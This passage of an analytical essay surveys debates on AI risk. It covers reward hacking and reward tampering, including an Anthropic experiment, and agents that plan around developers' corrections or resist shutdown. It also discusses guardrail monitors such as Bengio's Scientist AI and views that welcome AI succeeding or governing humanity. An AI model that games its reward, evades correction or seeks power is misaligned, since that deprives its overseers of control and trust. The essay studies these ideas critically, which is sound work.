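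They see other safety benefits. An agent that learns from experience could notice when it is upsetting people and change its behavior. Its progress would also be slower wherever it had to wait for physical results, as with a drug trial. But they acknowledge that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and that agents may be harder to understand if they stop thinking in human ways. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

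Steven Byrnes, who also reviewed Hawkins's book, agrees that powerful AI will probably be a reinforcement learner of this general kind. But in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) argues that the plan for adjustable rewards would fail. An agent rewarded for a user's heart rate, sleep and steps could get more reward by forcing the user to exercise for ever, or by strapping the step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for Spanish exam results could bribe the examiner. If the user's satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent could force the user to report being satisfied.

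He is unsure exactly how Silver and Sutton intend the adjustment to work. As he reads them, the system would choose from a large space of possible reward functions, and this doesn't help if every function in the space is dangerous when a powerful agent maximises it.

In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy give a reason to expect such trouble. People's reward functions often mix what they want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Step counts and exam results are both of the second kind. People want a high step count only as a sign or a cause of something else.

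Silver and Sutton could reply that the first person to find a step counter on a paint shaker would complain, and the reward would then change. Byrnes agrees that this works today. Developers run an agent, see what it gets wrong, switch it off, change the reward and try again. He expects this to keep working until agents can plan around the developers' corrections as they would any other obstacle. In the greenhouse example, that happens when the chance of getting caught falls below 0.25%.

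A commenter on the essay is more hopeful, and suggests that companies may have to solve the problem before they can build anything very powerful, because an agent that games its reward is often useless as well as unsafe. Byrnes doubts this. He thinks developers can make a profitable product by rewarding results that satisfy them, regardless of what the agent would do if it had the chance to take control.

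The commenter's argument gives some reason for hope, because a company can't sell an AI accountant that makes up figures. But commercial pressure only makes companies fix the faults that customers notice. An agent that behaves well because it would otherwise get caught looks the same to a customer as one that behaves well for better reasons.

Byrnes also thinks Sutton's kind of agent would lack the human habits that make today's language models safer. A language model picks up these habits, including kindness, by learning to continue human writing. An agent that learns from its own experience can watch people being kind and learn only that people behave this way. Most humans have inborn drives that make them care about others, but nobody knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for a machine. So if Sutton is right that AI will move away from human data, the pleasantness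 of today's chatbots should be less reassuring.

Byrnes believes that a safe reward function probably exists, and he is trying to find one. He criticizes Sutton partly for applying different standards to predictions about AIs' abilities and predictions about their motives. In one talk, Sutton said that AIs "don't even exist yet" and suggested that people might fear them because they distrust the unfamiliar. Yet in his essay with Silver, he confidently predicts what these AIs will be able to do. Byrnes is right that both kinds of prediction can come from studying the algorithms. However, his examples against the plan for adjustable rewards are thought experiments about agents far more capable than any that existed when he wrote. He also mentions real cases, such as a program that scored points in a boat-racing game by spinning in circles, but he thinks developers can still fix that kind of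 fault by changing the reward.

### Whether the learner wants the reward

All of this assumes that an agent trained with reward will try to get reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, disputed that in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022). When you eat a slice of pizza, your brain strengthens the thoughts that led you to eat it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It strengthens your desire for reward itself only if you were thinking about reward at the time.

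By the same reasoning, the greenhouse agent might come to care about healthy tomatoes if thoughts about tomatoes were guiding it when the rewards arrived. If it later worked out that it could fool the camera, it might also see that doing so would train it to care about photographs, and that the tomatoes would then do worse. That would give it a reason to leave the camera alone, much as a person who loves their family might refuse to try heroin. Turner adds that evolution selected humans for spreading their genes without making that our main aim. Similarly, selecting agents for high reward doesn't guarantee that they will want reward.

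Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, objected in the comments on Turner's essay that training should, over time, favour agents that care about the score. Suppose that on 95 evenings out of 100 the best photograph comes from the healthiest tomatoes, but on the other five the agent could score higher by turning a few blighted leaves away from the camera. An agent that cares about the score will turn the leaves and so score higher than one that cares about the tomatoes, and training favours whatever scores higher.

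Turner answers that training can only strengthen what the agent tries. An agent that never turns a leaf is never rewarded for it, and a clever agent might avoid turning one because it can foresee how the reward would change its values. This is a good answer if mistakes in the reward are rare and hard to find by accident, but a weaker one if they are common, because the agent will probably find some before it is clever enough to avoid them.

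Whether an agent seeks reward also depends on how it learns. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited his essay to methods that adjust an agent's behaviour directly, without a model of what will happen next. The agents that Silver and Sutton describe would plan using a world model that predicts future rewards, so it is much more natural to say that they are trying to get reward. But Byrnes points out that even such an agent usually judges a plan by a learned estimate of how good it is, which may differ from the reward the plan would actually bring. This makes the agent's eventual goals harder to predict, but not necessarily safer.

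Experiments give Turner some support. In 2024, Anthropic trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could cheat at, then gave it a chance to rewrite its own reward function. The model rewrote the function in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner distinguishes this from the much more common behavior of writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. A model that does this gets a good score in an unintended way, but may not be pursuing the score for its own sake. Turner has since become less confident that his view will hold for future systems. Language models learn what reward is before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to seek reward from the start.

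Turner's argument removes one reason an agent might be dangerous but leaves another. An agent that cares only about tomatoes has no reason to fool the camera, but it has a reason to resist anyone who wants to demolish the greenhouse. Reward learners could also end up caring about many other things, including some that nobody thought of.

### Sutton and Barto

Sutton founded modern reinforcement learning with Andrew Barto, his former doctoral supervisor. Their 1998 textbook has nearly 80,000 citations, according to Amii's *Rich Sutton, A.M. Turing Award Winner* (2025). In the 2018 edition, Sutton and Barto warn that an agent may find unexpected and even dangerous ways to get its environment to deliver reward. They compare this to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. So the field's best-known textbook already contains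 a version of the worry that Cohen and Byrnes develop.

When the two men won the Turing Award in March 2025, news reports described them as warning about the unsafe release of AI. It was Barto who told the *Financial Times* that releasing software to millions of people without safeguards was "not good engineering practice", and compared it to testing a bridge by having people use it. But Axios reported at the time that Barto thought current fears about AI were overblown.

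Barto's two opinions are compatible, because a person can think a badly tested bridge may well collapse without thinking it could destroy a country. His comparison is about how companies release products, and an engineer with any theory of intelligence could make it.

Sutton regards the eventual succession of AI or augmented humans as inevitable, and has described understanding intelligence as "one of the few great goods in the universe". When an interviewer from Sequoia Capital asked whether success at Oak Lab would make humans irrelevant, he said he didn't think so at all and that the world would become more interesting for them. But this is a hope, and his account of learning doesn't imply it.

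The views of two founders don't show what their whole field believes, and the 19 or so reinforcement learning researchers in Gates's interviews were too few to show it either. But Sutton and Barto worked on the same theory for decades, so that theory can't explain why they choose to warn about different things.

### Intelligence without goals

Yoshua Bengio, who became seriously worried about AI in 2023, accepts that the danger of a highly intelligent machine would come from goal-seeking. He concludes that people should try to build intelligence without it. In a 2025 paper, "Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks", he and his colleagues proposed what they call Scientist AI. That year he also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop the idea.

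Scientist AI would have two main parts. One would come up with theories that explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. A doctor could ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver. The system would have no goal that depended on whether anybody took the drug. Its designers would train it to describe the world accurately, without rewarding it for changing the world.

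Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for AI agents. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of serious harm and block the action if that probability was too high. The threshold would have to be very strict. An agent that took a million actions a day, each with just under a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, would cause about one disaster a day.

By Sutton's definition, Scientist AI wouldn't be intelligent, because it would have no goals. Bengio could accept that and stop calling it intelligent. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, has been very useful to biologists without pursuing anything in the world, and a system that did the same for the rest of science would be valuable whether or not it counted as intelligent.

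The more serious disagreement is about how capable such a system could become. If Sutton is right that knowledge has to come from acting and seeing what happens, Scientist AI will fall behind agents that run their own experiments. People could run the experiments it recommends, but they would be slower, and a company trying to beat its competitors might have an agent run them instead. Someone could also turn a good predictor into something close to an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio's proposal therefore depends on people choosing not to do this, or on the guardrail catching it.

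Turner has criticised Bengio for suggesting that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. But the case for Scientist AI depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can yet be sure what goals a powerful reinforcement learner will have. Turner's own account and Sutton's remark that the reward function is arbitrary both support that claim. Sutton's theory makes agency essential to intelligence, but a machine could satisfy it whether its goals were good or terrible.

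## Welcoming AI as humanity's successor

Sutton's theory of intelligence doesn't imply that intelligent machines will have good goals, yet he encourages people to welcome them as humanity's successors. Several other well-known researchers have also welcomed this, including some whose theories of intelligence are quite different from his. This attitude is called successionism, and its critics don't always distinguish it from expecting machines to take over or from having given up on preventing a takeover.

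### Four positions that sound alike

Someone who says AI will be running the world by 2060 might dread what they are predicting. They might want people to hand the important decisions to AI because they think it would make better ones. They might dislike the idea but think resistance is useless. Or they might think it would be good for AI to replace humans.

Suppose that in 2040 the world votes on a treaty that would keep AI permanently under human control. The treaty has a one in ten chance of passing. If it doesn't pass, engineers will choose which of two AIs runs the world. One would look after people indefinitely, and the other would let humanity die out painlessly and fill the galaxy with wiser minds.

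| | Campaigns for the treaty | Would vote for it if theirs were the deciding vote | Prefers the AI that lets humanity die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dmitri predicts a takeover | yes | yes | no |
| Elena thinks it unavoidable | no | yes | no |
| Farid wants to hand over decisions | no | no | no |
| Greta thinks replacement good | no | no | yes |

All four expect the treaty to fail. Elena stays at home because she thinks campaigning is hopeless, but she would be delighted to be wrong. Farid wants an AI in charge of a world that still has people in it. Only Greta is clearly a successionist, though a milder successionist might be happy with either AI.

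### Sutton's forecast

Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument that succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

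The premise about government matters because only a body with authority over everyone could reliably call a halt. None of the premises is about reinforcement learning, and the argument is compatible with any theory of intelligence that machines could satisfy. Jaeger, who thinks algorithms will never have general intelligence, would reject the argument, but almost anyone who thinks intelligence can run on any hardware could accept it.

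Many people who fear AI accept something like Sutton's argument. Patel agreed with all four premises and the conclusion, and was still worried. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, calls successionist ideologies false and dangerous. But his summary of the core argument for AI risk is that it is hard to see why we would stay in control of minds much more powerful than ours, which is nearly Sutton's fourth premise.

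Sutton told Patel that the four premises seem "clear and sure to happen". That is too strong, because countries can agree on restrictions without a world government, as they did when they phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be harder to restrict, since those chemicals had affordable substitutes and a single factory that broke the rules did little damage. But advanced AI depends on chips that very few companies can make, which would make restrictions easier to enforce.

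The premise about power is also uncertain, at least over the next few decades. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports a lecture in which Ball argued that people who expect AI to displace humans have overestimated the speed. If someone had described today's AI to them five or ten years ago, he said, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. He admitted that he could be wrong, for example if companies run by AI begin to outcompete companies run by people. Sutton could reply that slow displacement is consistent with his premise, because he said only "over time".

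His conclusion also allows for two very different futures, in which either AI or augmented humans succeed humanity. A person who would hate to see machines replace her grandchildren might be pleased to see her grandchildren get better memories.

### From inevitable to good

In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton says that people can view AI as the inevitable next big step in the universe's development. In that case, he says, they should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

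Even if succession is inevitable, it doesn't follow that people should welcome it. Everybody's grandmother will die, but her family doesn't welcome her death, and they care a great deal about whether she dies at 70 or 95. Trying to prevent an inevitable succession forever would be pointless, but people could still try to delay it or influence what kind they get. Sutton agrees that some kinds would be bad. He needs other reasons to welcome succession, and he gives several.

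One argument for welcoming AI as a successor is that people should step back from being human and take the point of view of the universe. Sutton counts the arrival of designed beings as one of the universe's four great stages, after dust, stars and life. In his view, the most interesting things in the world until now have been replicators, such as plants and people, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. People will understand the intelligent machines they design, so they can change those machines deliberately, and the machines can then design others.

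But the universe doesn't have preferences, and a major transition can be a disaster for those alive at the time. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes began to fill the air with oxygen, which probably poisoned many other microbes. To call the age of design an improvement, Sutton has to say what makes one stage better than another.

The contrast between replication and design also fits current AI badly. Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them, and developers often can't explain what their models do. Anthropic's investigators had to rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with different clues to find out why the model had kept attacking. Sutton could say he is looking forward to AI that its makers understand, but then his pride in it depends on their understanding it first. In the ungoverned world of his first premise, a company that waits until it understands its AI may lose to one that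 doesn't wait.

Sutton also suggested that we could regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel replied that the Nazis were human too, and that if we knew the next generation would be Nazis, we would be very worried about handing power to them, even though we were related to them.

Patel is right, and Sutton's own description of kinship as a choice makes the problem worse, because choosing to regard an AI as a child doesn't change how it behaves. Parents have good reasons to trust most children with the future, because children have human brains and years of human company. Calling an AI a child doesn't give it either of those. Children who inherit from their parents also don't usually stop the neighbours' children from inheriting anything. Kulveit similarly says that most people want their own children to inherit the future, and that successionism denies them this.

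Patel thought that people should at least try to give AIs good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, as parents do for their children. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. But he liked the idea of teaching general principles, and he added that change should be voluntary, not imposed.

This condition is demanding. A change that will happen whatever people want isn't voluntary in the ordinary sense. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll in which eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. If Sutton took his condition seriously, he would have to want the treaty to pass whenever most people wanted it, even if he voted against it.

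Another of his reasons is that the present isn't very good. He told Patel that people who like the current situation will naturally be more suspicious of change, and that he thinks the situation is "pretty bad". This is a better reason than it may sound. Suppose you rate humanity's present course at s on a scale from 0 to 100, and you think succession will lead to a future worth 100 with probability p and to one worth nothing otherwise. The gamble is then better than the present course if

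100p > s

Two people could agree about everything AI will do and still disagree about whether to welcome it, because a person who rates the present course at 80 needs p to be above 80%, while a person who rates it at 20 only needs p to be above 20%.

But the comparison omits the option of waiting. If p is 40% today and would be 70% after fifty years of work on AI and on ourselves, even the person who rates the present at 20 should want to wait, unless waiting is itself very harmful or dangerous. Kulveit argues similarly that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, and that a wiser humanity could better decide whether to hand anything over. Patel made the related point that a Russian who disliked the tsar should still have asked what kind of revolution was on offer.

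Sutton also pointed out that most people have no influence over who controls nuclear weapons or governments, but under succession the few people who do have influence would lose it.

His remaining reason is political. He says in the abstract of his talk that we should avoid centralised control based on fear, of AIs as well as of people, and seek decentralised cooperation. He told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future must go one particular way, because people with different plans for it will then come into conflict.

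This argument has some force, since an authority strong enough to stop everyone from building superintelligence could abuse its power in many other ways. But it is an argument against one way of preventing succession, and it doesn't show that succession would be good. It also fits poorly with his forecast that the most intelligent things will end up with the resources and power, because control could then become more centralised than it has ever been. Cooperation requires that both sides have something to offer or some ability to refuse, and humans might have neither.

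### Moravec, Minsky and Schmidhuber

Three of the best-known successionists, or near-successionists, have theories of intelligence that differ from Sutton's, which is based on learning from reward. If his theory had led him to welcome AI as humanity's successor, we might expect them to be less welcoming.

Moravec thought robots were the surest route to intelligent machines, and he expected their development to follow the course of animal evolution. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) compares industrial machines without computers to single-celled organisms, and the best robots of the time to simple invertebrates. He expected more computing power to produce machines like reptiles and then machines that learn like mammals.

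In his 1999 book *Robot*, Moravec acknowledged that intelligent machines could displace us from existence rather quickly. This alarmed him less than it did many people, because he considered these machines our progeny and humanity's best chance of a long-term future. Some of them would be former humans who had moved their minds into machines. He thought we should give our successors every advantage and bow out when we had nothing more to contribute, though we could probably arrange a comfortable retirement first, with tame superintelligences to look after us for a while. Because he expected this retirement to be temporary, Moravec is one of the clearest cases of Greta's position.

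Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, had a theory of intelligence almost opposite to Sutton's. He thought a mind is a society of many simple parts, none intelligent by itself, and rejected the idea that intelligence has one basic principle. A child who builds a tower of blocks, for instance, uses one part to find a block, another to grasp it, and others to decide when to stop.

Minsky (1994), in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, begins with the failings of the human body. He expects people to replace worn-out body parts, then add to their brains, and eventually replace their brains entirely using nanotechnology. To show that this isn't hopeless, he cites research suggesting that people store about two bits a second in long-term memory. Someone who learned at that rate for twelve hours a day for a hundred years would store

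2 × 3,600 × 12 × 365 × 100 ≈ 3.2 billion bits

which would fit on a compact disc. He adds that a machine mind might think a million times faster than ours, so that half a minute would seem like a year to it.

He ends by answering the question in his title. Robots will inherit the Earth, he says, but they will be our children. He argues that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in evolution, and that our job is to make sure this work doesn't end in meaningless waste.

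If a mind is a collection of parts, as Minsky's theory holds, somebody could replace the parts one at a time, and there might be no moment at which the person disappeared. The successor could then be the same person, or at least as closely related to the original as an adult is to the child they were at five. But this reassurance applies only to successors that start out as people, not to an AI that a company trains from scratch.

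Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist whose group developed an influential kind of neural network, has a theory about curiosity. A curious agent, he thinks, gets a reward whenever it finds a shorter way to describe what it has observed:

curiosity reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

An agent that watches a traffic light for an hour and records once a second whether it is red or green needs 3,600 bits. If it then notices that the light changes every thirty seconds, it might need only 100 bits to store the rule, and it earns 3,500 points, one for each bit saved. From then on the light is boring. Static on a television is boring from the start, because the agent can never find a pattern in it. Schmidhuber thinks the same drive to find patterns explains science, art and jokes.

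In a 2015 question-and-answer session on Reddit, he advised people to think of humanity as a small stepping stone on the universe's path towards greater complexity, and to be content with that role. He expects AIs to spread through the solar system and then the galaxy. He has suggested that AIs will mostly be interested in one another, so people may not have much to fear from them.

We can't tell from his theory of curiosity whether he is right about that. A curious machine would find people rewarding as long as it was learning to predict them. It might protect us for that reason, or experiment on us, or lose interest and use our land for something else. The theory also doesn't imply that more complexity is better.

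A successionist doesn't have to value complexity or any other single quantity. A commenter on the essay *Alignment and succession* agrees that we should distrust any formula that gives its highest score to a uniform cloud of gas. But they point out that replacing every human with a copy of Claude 3 Opus, an older language model, would also be succession, and wouldn't maximise anything.

### A theory of value

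Sutton, Moravec, Minsky and Schmidhuber agree that machines can have whatever makes humans intelligent, though they disagree about whether intelligence has one principle or many and about how much robots matter. Successionism more or less requires that shared belief, since few people would want to leave the Earth to machines they thought were unintelligent. But Bostrom and Häggström also hold it, and they are among the people most worried about existential catastrophe.

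The four stand apart in believing that the most important thing about humanity is something machines could continue, such as understanding, design or growing complexity, and that it matters much less who continues it. Minsky noticed how unusual his values were. When he tried out his ideas on several groups, he was amazed that at least three-quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already too long. His scientist friends mostly disagreed, because they had so many things left to find out.

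Successionists can still use a theory of intelligence to judge whether they are likely to get what they value. If the orthogonality thesis is true, a superintelligence could replace humanity and then make only paperclips forever, which would disappoint Greta as much as Dmitri. Sutton's remark that the reward function is arbitrary should therefore worry him even if he has no special attachment to humans. Successionists have nearly as much reason as anyone else to care about alignment, though for them it would mean alignment with knowledge or beauty, and not necessarily with humans.

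It also matters whether the successors would feel anything. In his 2014 book, Bostrom imagined a technologically brilliant civilisation in which nobody is conscious, and compared it to a Disneyland without children. Someone who values happiness would think such a world worthless, though someone who values knowledge for its own sake might not. None of the four theories of intelligence settles whether a machine that satisfied it would be conscious.

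Kulveit says that successionists often defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, then rely on the much bolder claim that the kind we will get by default is good. The criticism fits Sutton fairly well. He admits that succession could go badly, but his arguments from the universe's point of view, kinship and dissatisfaction with the present would support the bad versions about as strongly as the good ones.

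Some people openly defend the gamble. *AI #161 Part 2*, a round-up of AI news, quotes Michael Druggan, a former employee of the AI company xAI. When someone told him they would prefer their child to live, he answered "Selfish tbh". He then explained that he doesn't think extinction is good in itself, and that in his ideal future humans live peacefully alongside superintelligence. But he thinks superintelligence is valuable enough to be worth the risk. In the imaginary vote, he would presumably oppose the treaty and then choose the AI that looks after people, as Farid would, but for a different reason.

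### Why the idea might spread

Kulveit mainly tries to explain why successionist ideas spread, whether or not they are true. Many people who build AI know the argument that it could end in disaster, but they also want to think of themselves as good people, and holding both thoughts while making AI more powerful is unpleasant. People also feel sad about becoming obsolete and want to be on the winning side of history. Ideas that relieve this discomfort tend to spread, and successionism relieves it very well because it treats the disaster as progress and casts the people building AI as heroes.

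He thinks such ideologies recombine existing ideas, including contempt for humanity, analogies with the fight against racism, and claims that history has a direction. Another is the comparison of AIs to children, for which he quotes Moravec and Sutton. He also expects AI systems to spread milder versions of these ideologies, because chatbots that claim to be conscious can persuade users to protect them.

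Even if people believe in successionism because it makes them feel better, it could still be true, as Kulveit recognises. Many true beliefs make people feel better. Critics' views can also be explained psychologically. Sutton, for example, has suggested that people fear AI because they distrust the unfamiliar.

Kulveit's account also explains poorly how the idea began. Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988 and Minsky wrote his essay in 1994, when hardly anyone was accusing AI researchers of endangering the world, so they had little guilt to relieve. The account better explains why people took up these ideas later. It can also be tested, because it implies that successionism should be more common among people who work on advanced AI than among similar people who don't, and should become more common as AGI gets closer.

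Kulveit thinks some defences of humanity are weak. He expects people who deny that AI can do much to lose the argument as AI improves, and he considers it unsound to deny flatly that AIs could ever matter morally. His own arguments rely more on caution and consent. He argues that we don't understand consciousness or value very well, so replacing humanity might permanently destroy something we haven't understood.

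### The dispute of November 2026

In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November 2026), Mills reported that it had become common among some of Anthropic's employees to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Mills also quoted a company slide from several years earlier that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

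The article collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that we would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." In a 2024 essay he described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in humans. He also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both spoken in favor of human control without naming Anthropic.

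Amodei replied the same day, calling it absurd to suggest he wanted to "surrender human free will", according to Castro (2026) in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said people should never give up legitimate government or the right to run their own affairs, even to make society safer or more efficient. He thought Axios had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

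Mills (2026) reports in a follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, that the CEO thinks letting AI complete such tasks is clearly desirable in many cases. The CEO also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

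The belief that Axios attributed to Anthropic's employees is Farid's. It combines a forecast ("will") with a recommendation ("should"), but it isn't successionism in Greta's sense because the humans survive and are supposed to benefit. Amodei's stated position differs from both. He is willing to delegate tasks but says people must keep the power to govern.

That distinction depends on whether people can take the power back. A city that lets AI drive its buses can hire drivers again next year, but it may be unable to reverse a decision to let AI appoint its council. But small steps add up. If AI runs the buses, hospitals, power grid and tax office for thirty years, the council may still have the legal right to dismiss it but have nobody left who could do the work. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics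 or science.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supports handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, says that the denial matches his other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks that it is reasonable to infer support for handover from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been more explicit. Anthropic and the executives who criticised handover both had commercial motives, since Anthropic had just gone public and the executives were its competitors. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects instead that nobody voted for the attempt to build AGI.

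Mowshowitz argues that opposing a handover to AI isn't a plan for preventing one, because no company has a stable way to keep control of superintelligent AI once it exists. Every alternative to handover he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. If he is right, executives who sincerely want humans to stay in charge may still be bringing about a handover by building it.

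Others are closer to Elena. Ball says that AI researchers share a "silent consensus" that machines will displace humans as the main force in society, and that they agree because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He says he despises it. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a big AI company who told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome" but that he couldn't see any other option. His real fear was that everyone might die.

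Elon Musk's view is harder to classify. Mills reports his prediction that humans will become "like pet Labradors", but that is only a forecast. Teslo quotes him calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (meaning humanity). That is closer to Greta's view.

None of these statements depends on a particular theory of intelligence. The companies involved build much the same kind of AI, and many of the people in this debate expect it to become superintelligent but disagree about who should be in charge once it does.

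### How common successionism is

No survey with a proper sample seems to have asked AI researchers whether they would welcome replacement by AI. After three weeks in San Francisco, Teslo wrote that she had overheard people say human extinction would be acceptable if something better followed. She didn't think successionism was common, but she thought handover was much more popular. Williams reports her estimate, which is only a personal impression, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it.

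The poll in Fortune covers the general public's views on human control of AI, so it doesn't measure successionism either. Some people who want AI under human control may expect it to escape anyway, and some of the remaining fifth may have no opinion. To count successionists, researchers would have to ask people what they want separately from what they expect, since Dmitri and Greta would give the same forecast.

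## Changes of mind and other causes of risk views

If researchers' theories of intelligence drive their views on AI risk, someone who adopts a new theory should soon change their view of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, Douglas Hofstadter and Yoshua Bengio all became much more worried about AI around 2023, and their explanations show that they changed their minds about different things.

### Hinton and the advantage of copies

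Hinton long thought that computer models were less powerful than the brain, according to MIT Sloan's report on a talk he gave in May 2023. He told New Zealand's public broadcaster, RNZ (2024), that he began to doubt this at the start of 2023, while trying to make AI use less energy.

A brain runs on very little power, so Hinton considered computers that would work more like one. Hinton (2023) explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that such a computer would learn to exploit the quirks of its own hardware, so its computation would be "mortal", meaning that its knowledge would be lost when the machine stopped working. A new computer could learn to imitate the old one's outputs, but this would be slow, as it is when human pupils learn from teachers.

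Digital computers use more energy than brains, but thousands of them can run the same model. Each copy can study different data, and the copies can then share what they have learned by averaging the changes to their weights. Suppose one copy reads French law and another reads chemistry. Training on the law would raise one weight by 0.04 and training on the chemistry would lower it by 0.02, so both copies raise it by the average, 0.01. Doing this for billions of weights gives each copy much of the benefit of the other's reading. Hinton concluded that digital computation is probably far better than biology at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

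Hinton's new theory explains only part of his new fear. It leads him to forecast very intelligent machines, but the ability to share weights doesn't imply that they will want to take control. He adds that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control, so the most urgent research question is how to make sure it never wants to. He even expects digital minds to be less susceptible to religion and war, because they did not evolve.

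Hinton also changed his expectations about timing. WHYY's *4 dangers that most worry AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton* quotes him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI systems would become more intelligent than people, and that he thought they were already very close. He told the *New York Times* that he had once thought this was 30 to 50 years away or even longer. He also told *The Spectator Australia* that he was shocked that a Google language model could explain why a joke was funny.

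His opinion about control seems to have changed much less. In a 2015 *New Yorker* article about Bostrom, Hinton said that he expected nothing of the kind before 2070, and that less intelligent things don't have a good track record of controlling more intelligent ones. *'Sock puppets'*, by the journalist Shivaune Field (2026), describes a November 2026 lecture in which he said almost the same. He compared human supervision of a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things.

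By 2015 Hinton already held a premise that makes superintelligence frightening, but he expected superintelligence to arrive too late to concern him. His new view of digital learning raised his alarm by changing that forecast. This view was about how efficiently digital computers learn compared with brains, rather than about the usual subjects of bodies, rewards or world models. The comparison could therefore surprise even someone who had never doubted that computers could be intelligent.

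### Hofstadter's collapsing beliefs

Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, wrote the 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which argues that a self arises from loops in which a system represents itself. He also thinks making analogies is the core of thought. For decades he expected machines that could rival people to be very far off. In a June 2022 article in *The Economist*, he described asking the language model GPT-3 when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time. The reply was October 2016. He took such replies as evidence that the model had no idea what it was talking about.

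A year later he told the podcast *Game Thinking* that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. Newer models had made him wonder whether the human mind was less complex than he had thought when he wrote his books. His own theory relies on loops, so he was particularly puzzled that so much apparent thinking could come from a network that passes signals in only one direction as it produces each word. (Each new word is then fed back in as input, which is a kind of loop.) He expected AI to leave humanity behind soon, and said he thought about this every day and found it depressing.

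Of the three, Hofstadter changed his theory of mind the most, but his dread of AI predates the language models. Melanie Mitchell, his former student, opens her 2019 book on AI with a 2014 meeting at Google where he told the engineers he was terrified. A program that composed convincing imitations of Chopin had upset him years earlier. He feared that creativity and emotional depth might turn out to be simple tricks, which he would find dreadful even if the machines never harmed anyone. A survey question about the probability of extinction would miss much of what troubles him.

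Mitchell worked with Hofstadter on programs that make analogies and shares much of his view of thinking. She has studied the same language models closely, but she kept most of her theory while Hofstadter gave up much of his. She remained sceptical both of the models' understanding and of the standard arguments about superintelligence.

### Bengio's dates and responsibilities

Bengio's theory of intelligence doesn't seem to have changed much in 2023. He had argued since at least 2019 that neural networks were good at fast, intuitive judgements but lacked slow, deliberate reasoning. After ChatGPT appeared, he still thought something like this reasoning was missing, but he now thought researchers might soon supply it.

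His estimate of when human-level AI would arrive changed a great deal. He told a US Senate committee in July 2023 that he and other leading researchers had thought it was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. That summer he wrote that superhuman AI was likely 5 to 20 years away. His argument that it could be dangerous relied on premises he had no reason to reject before, such as that brains are biological machines and that computers can have larger memories and exchange information faster.

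Bengio has also written about why he hadn't worried sooner. He had read Stuart Russell's 2019 book about AI and control, so he knew the arguments. In an August 2023 blog post, he discussed how hard it is for researchers to accept that work they are proud of might do great harm. He has since described thinking about the future his children and young grandson would have. These changes in how responsible he felt and how closely he looked at the risks did not require a new idea about what intelligence is. His proposal to build AI without goals came later, so it is better understood as a response to his worry than as its cause.

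### What the three cases leave out

People know about these changes of mind because they were dramatic. A researcher who decided in 2023 that digital minds might be better than ours, but felt no more worried than before, would have attracted little press coverage. To find out whether a new theory makes researchers more worried, someone would have to count those who changed their theory without becoming more worried, as well as those who became alarmed while keeping their old theory. Bengio appears to be in the last group, which suggests that researchers can become alarmed without adopting a new theory.

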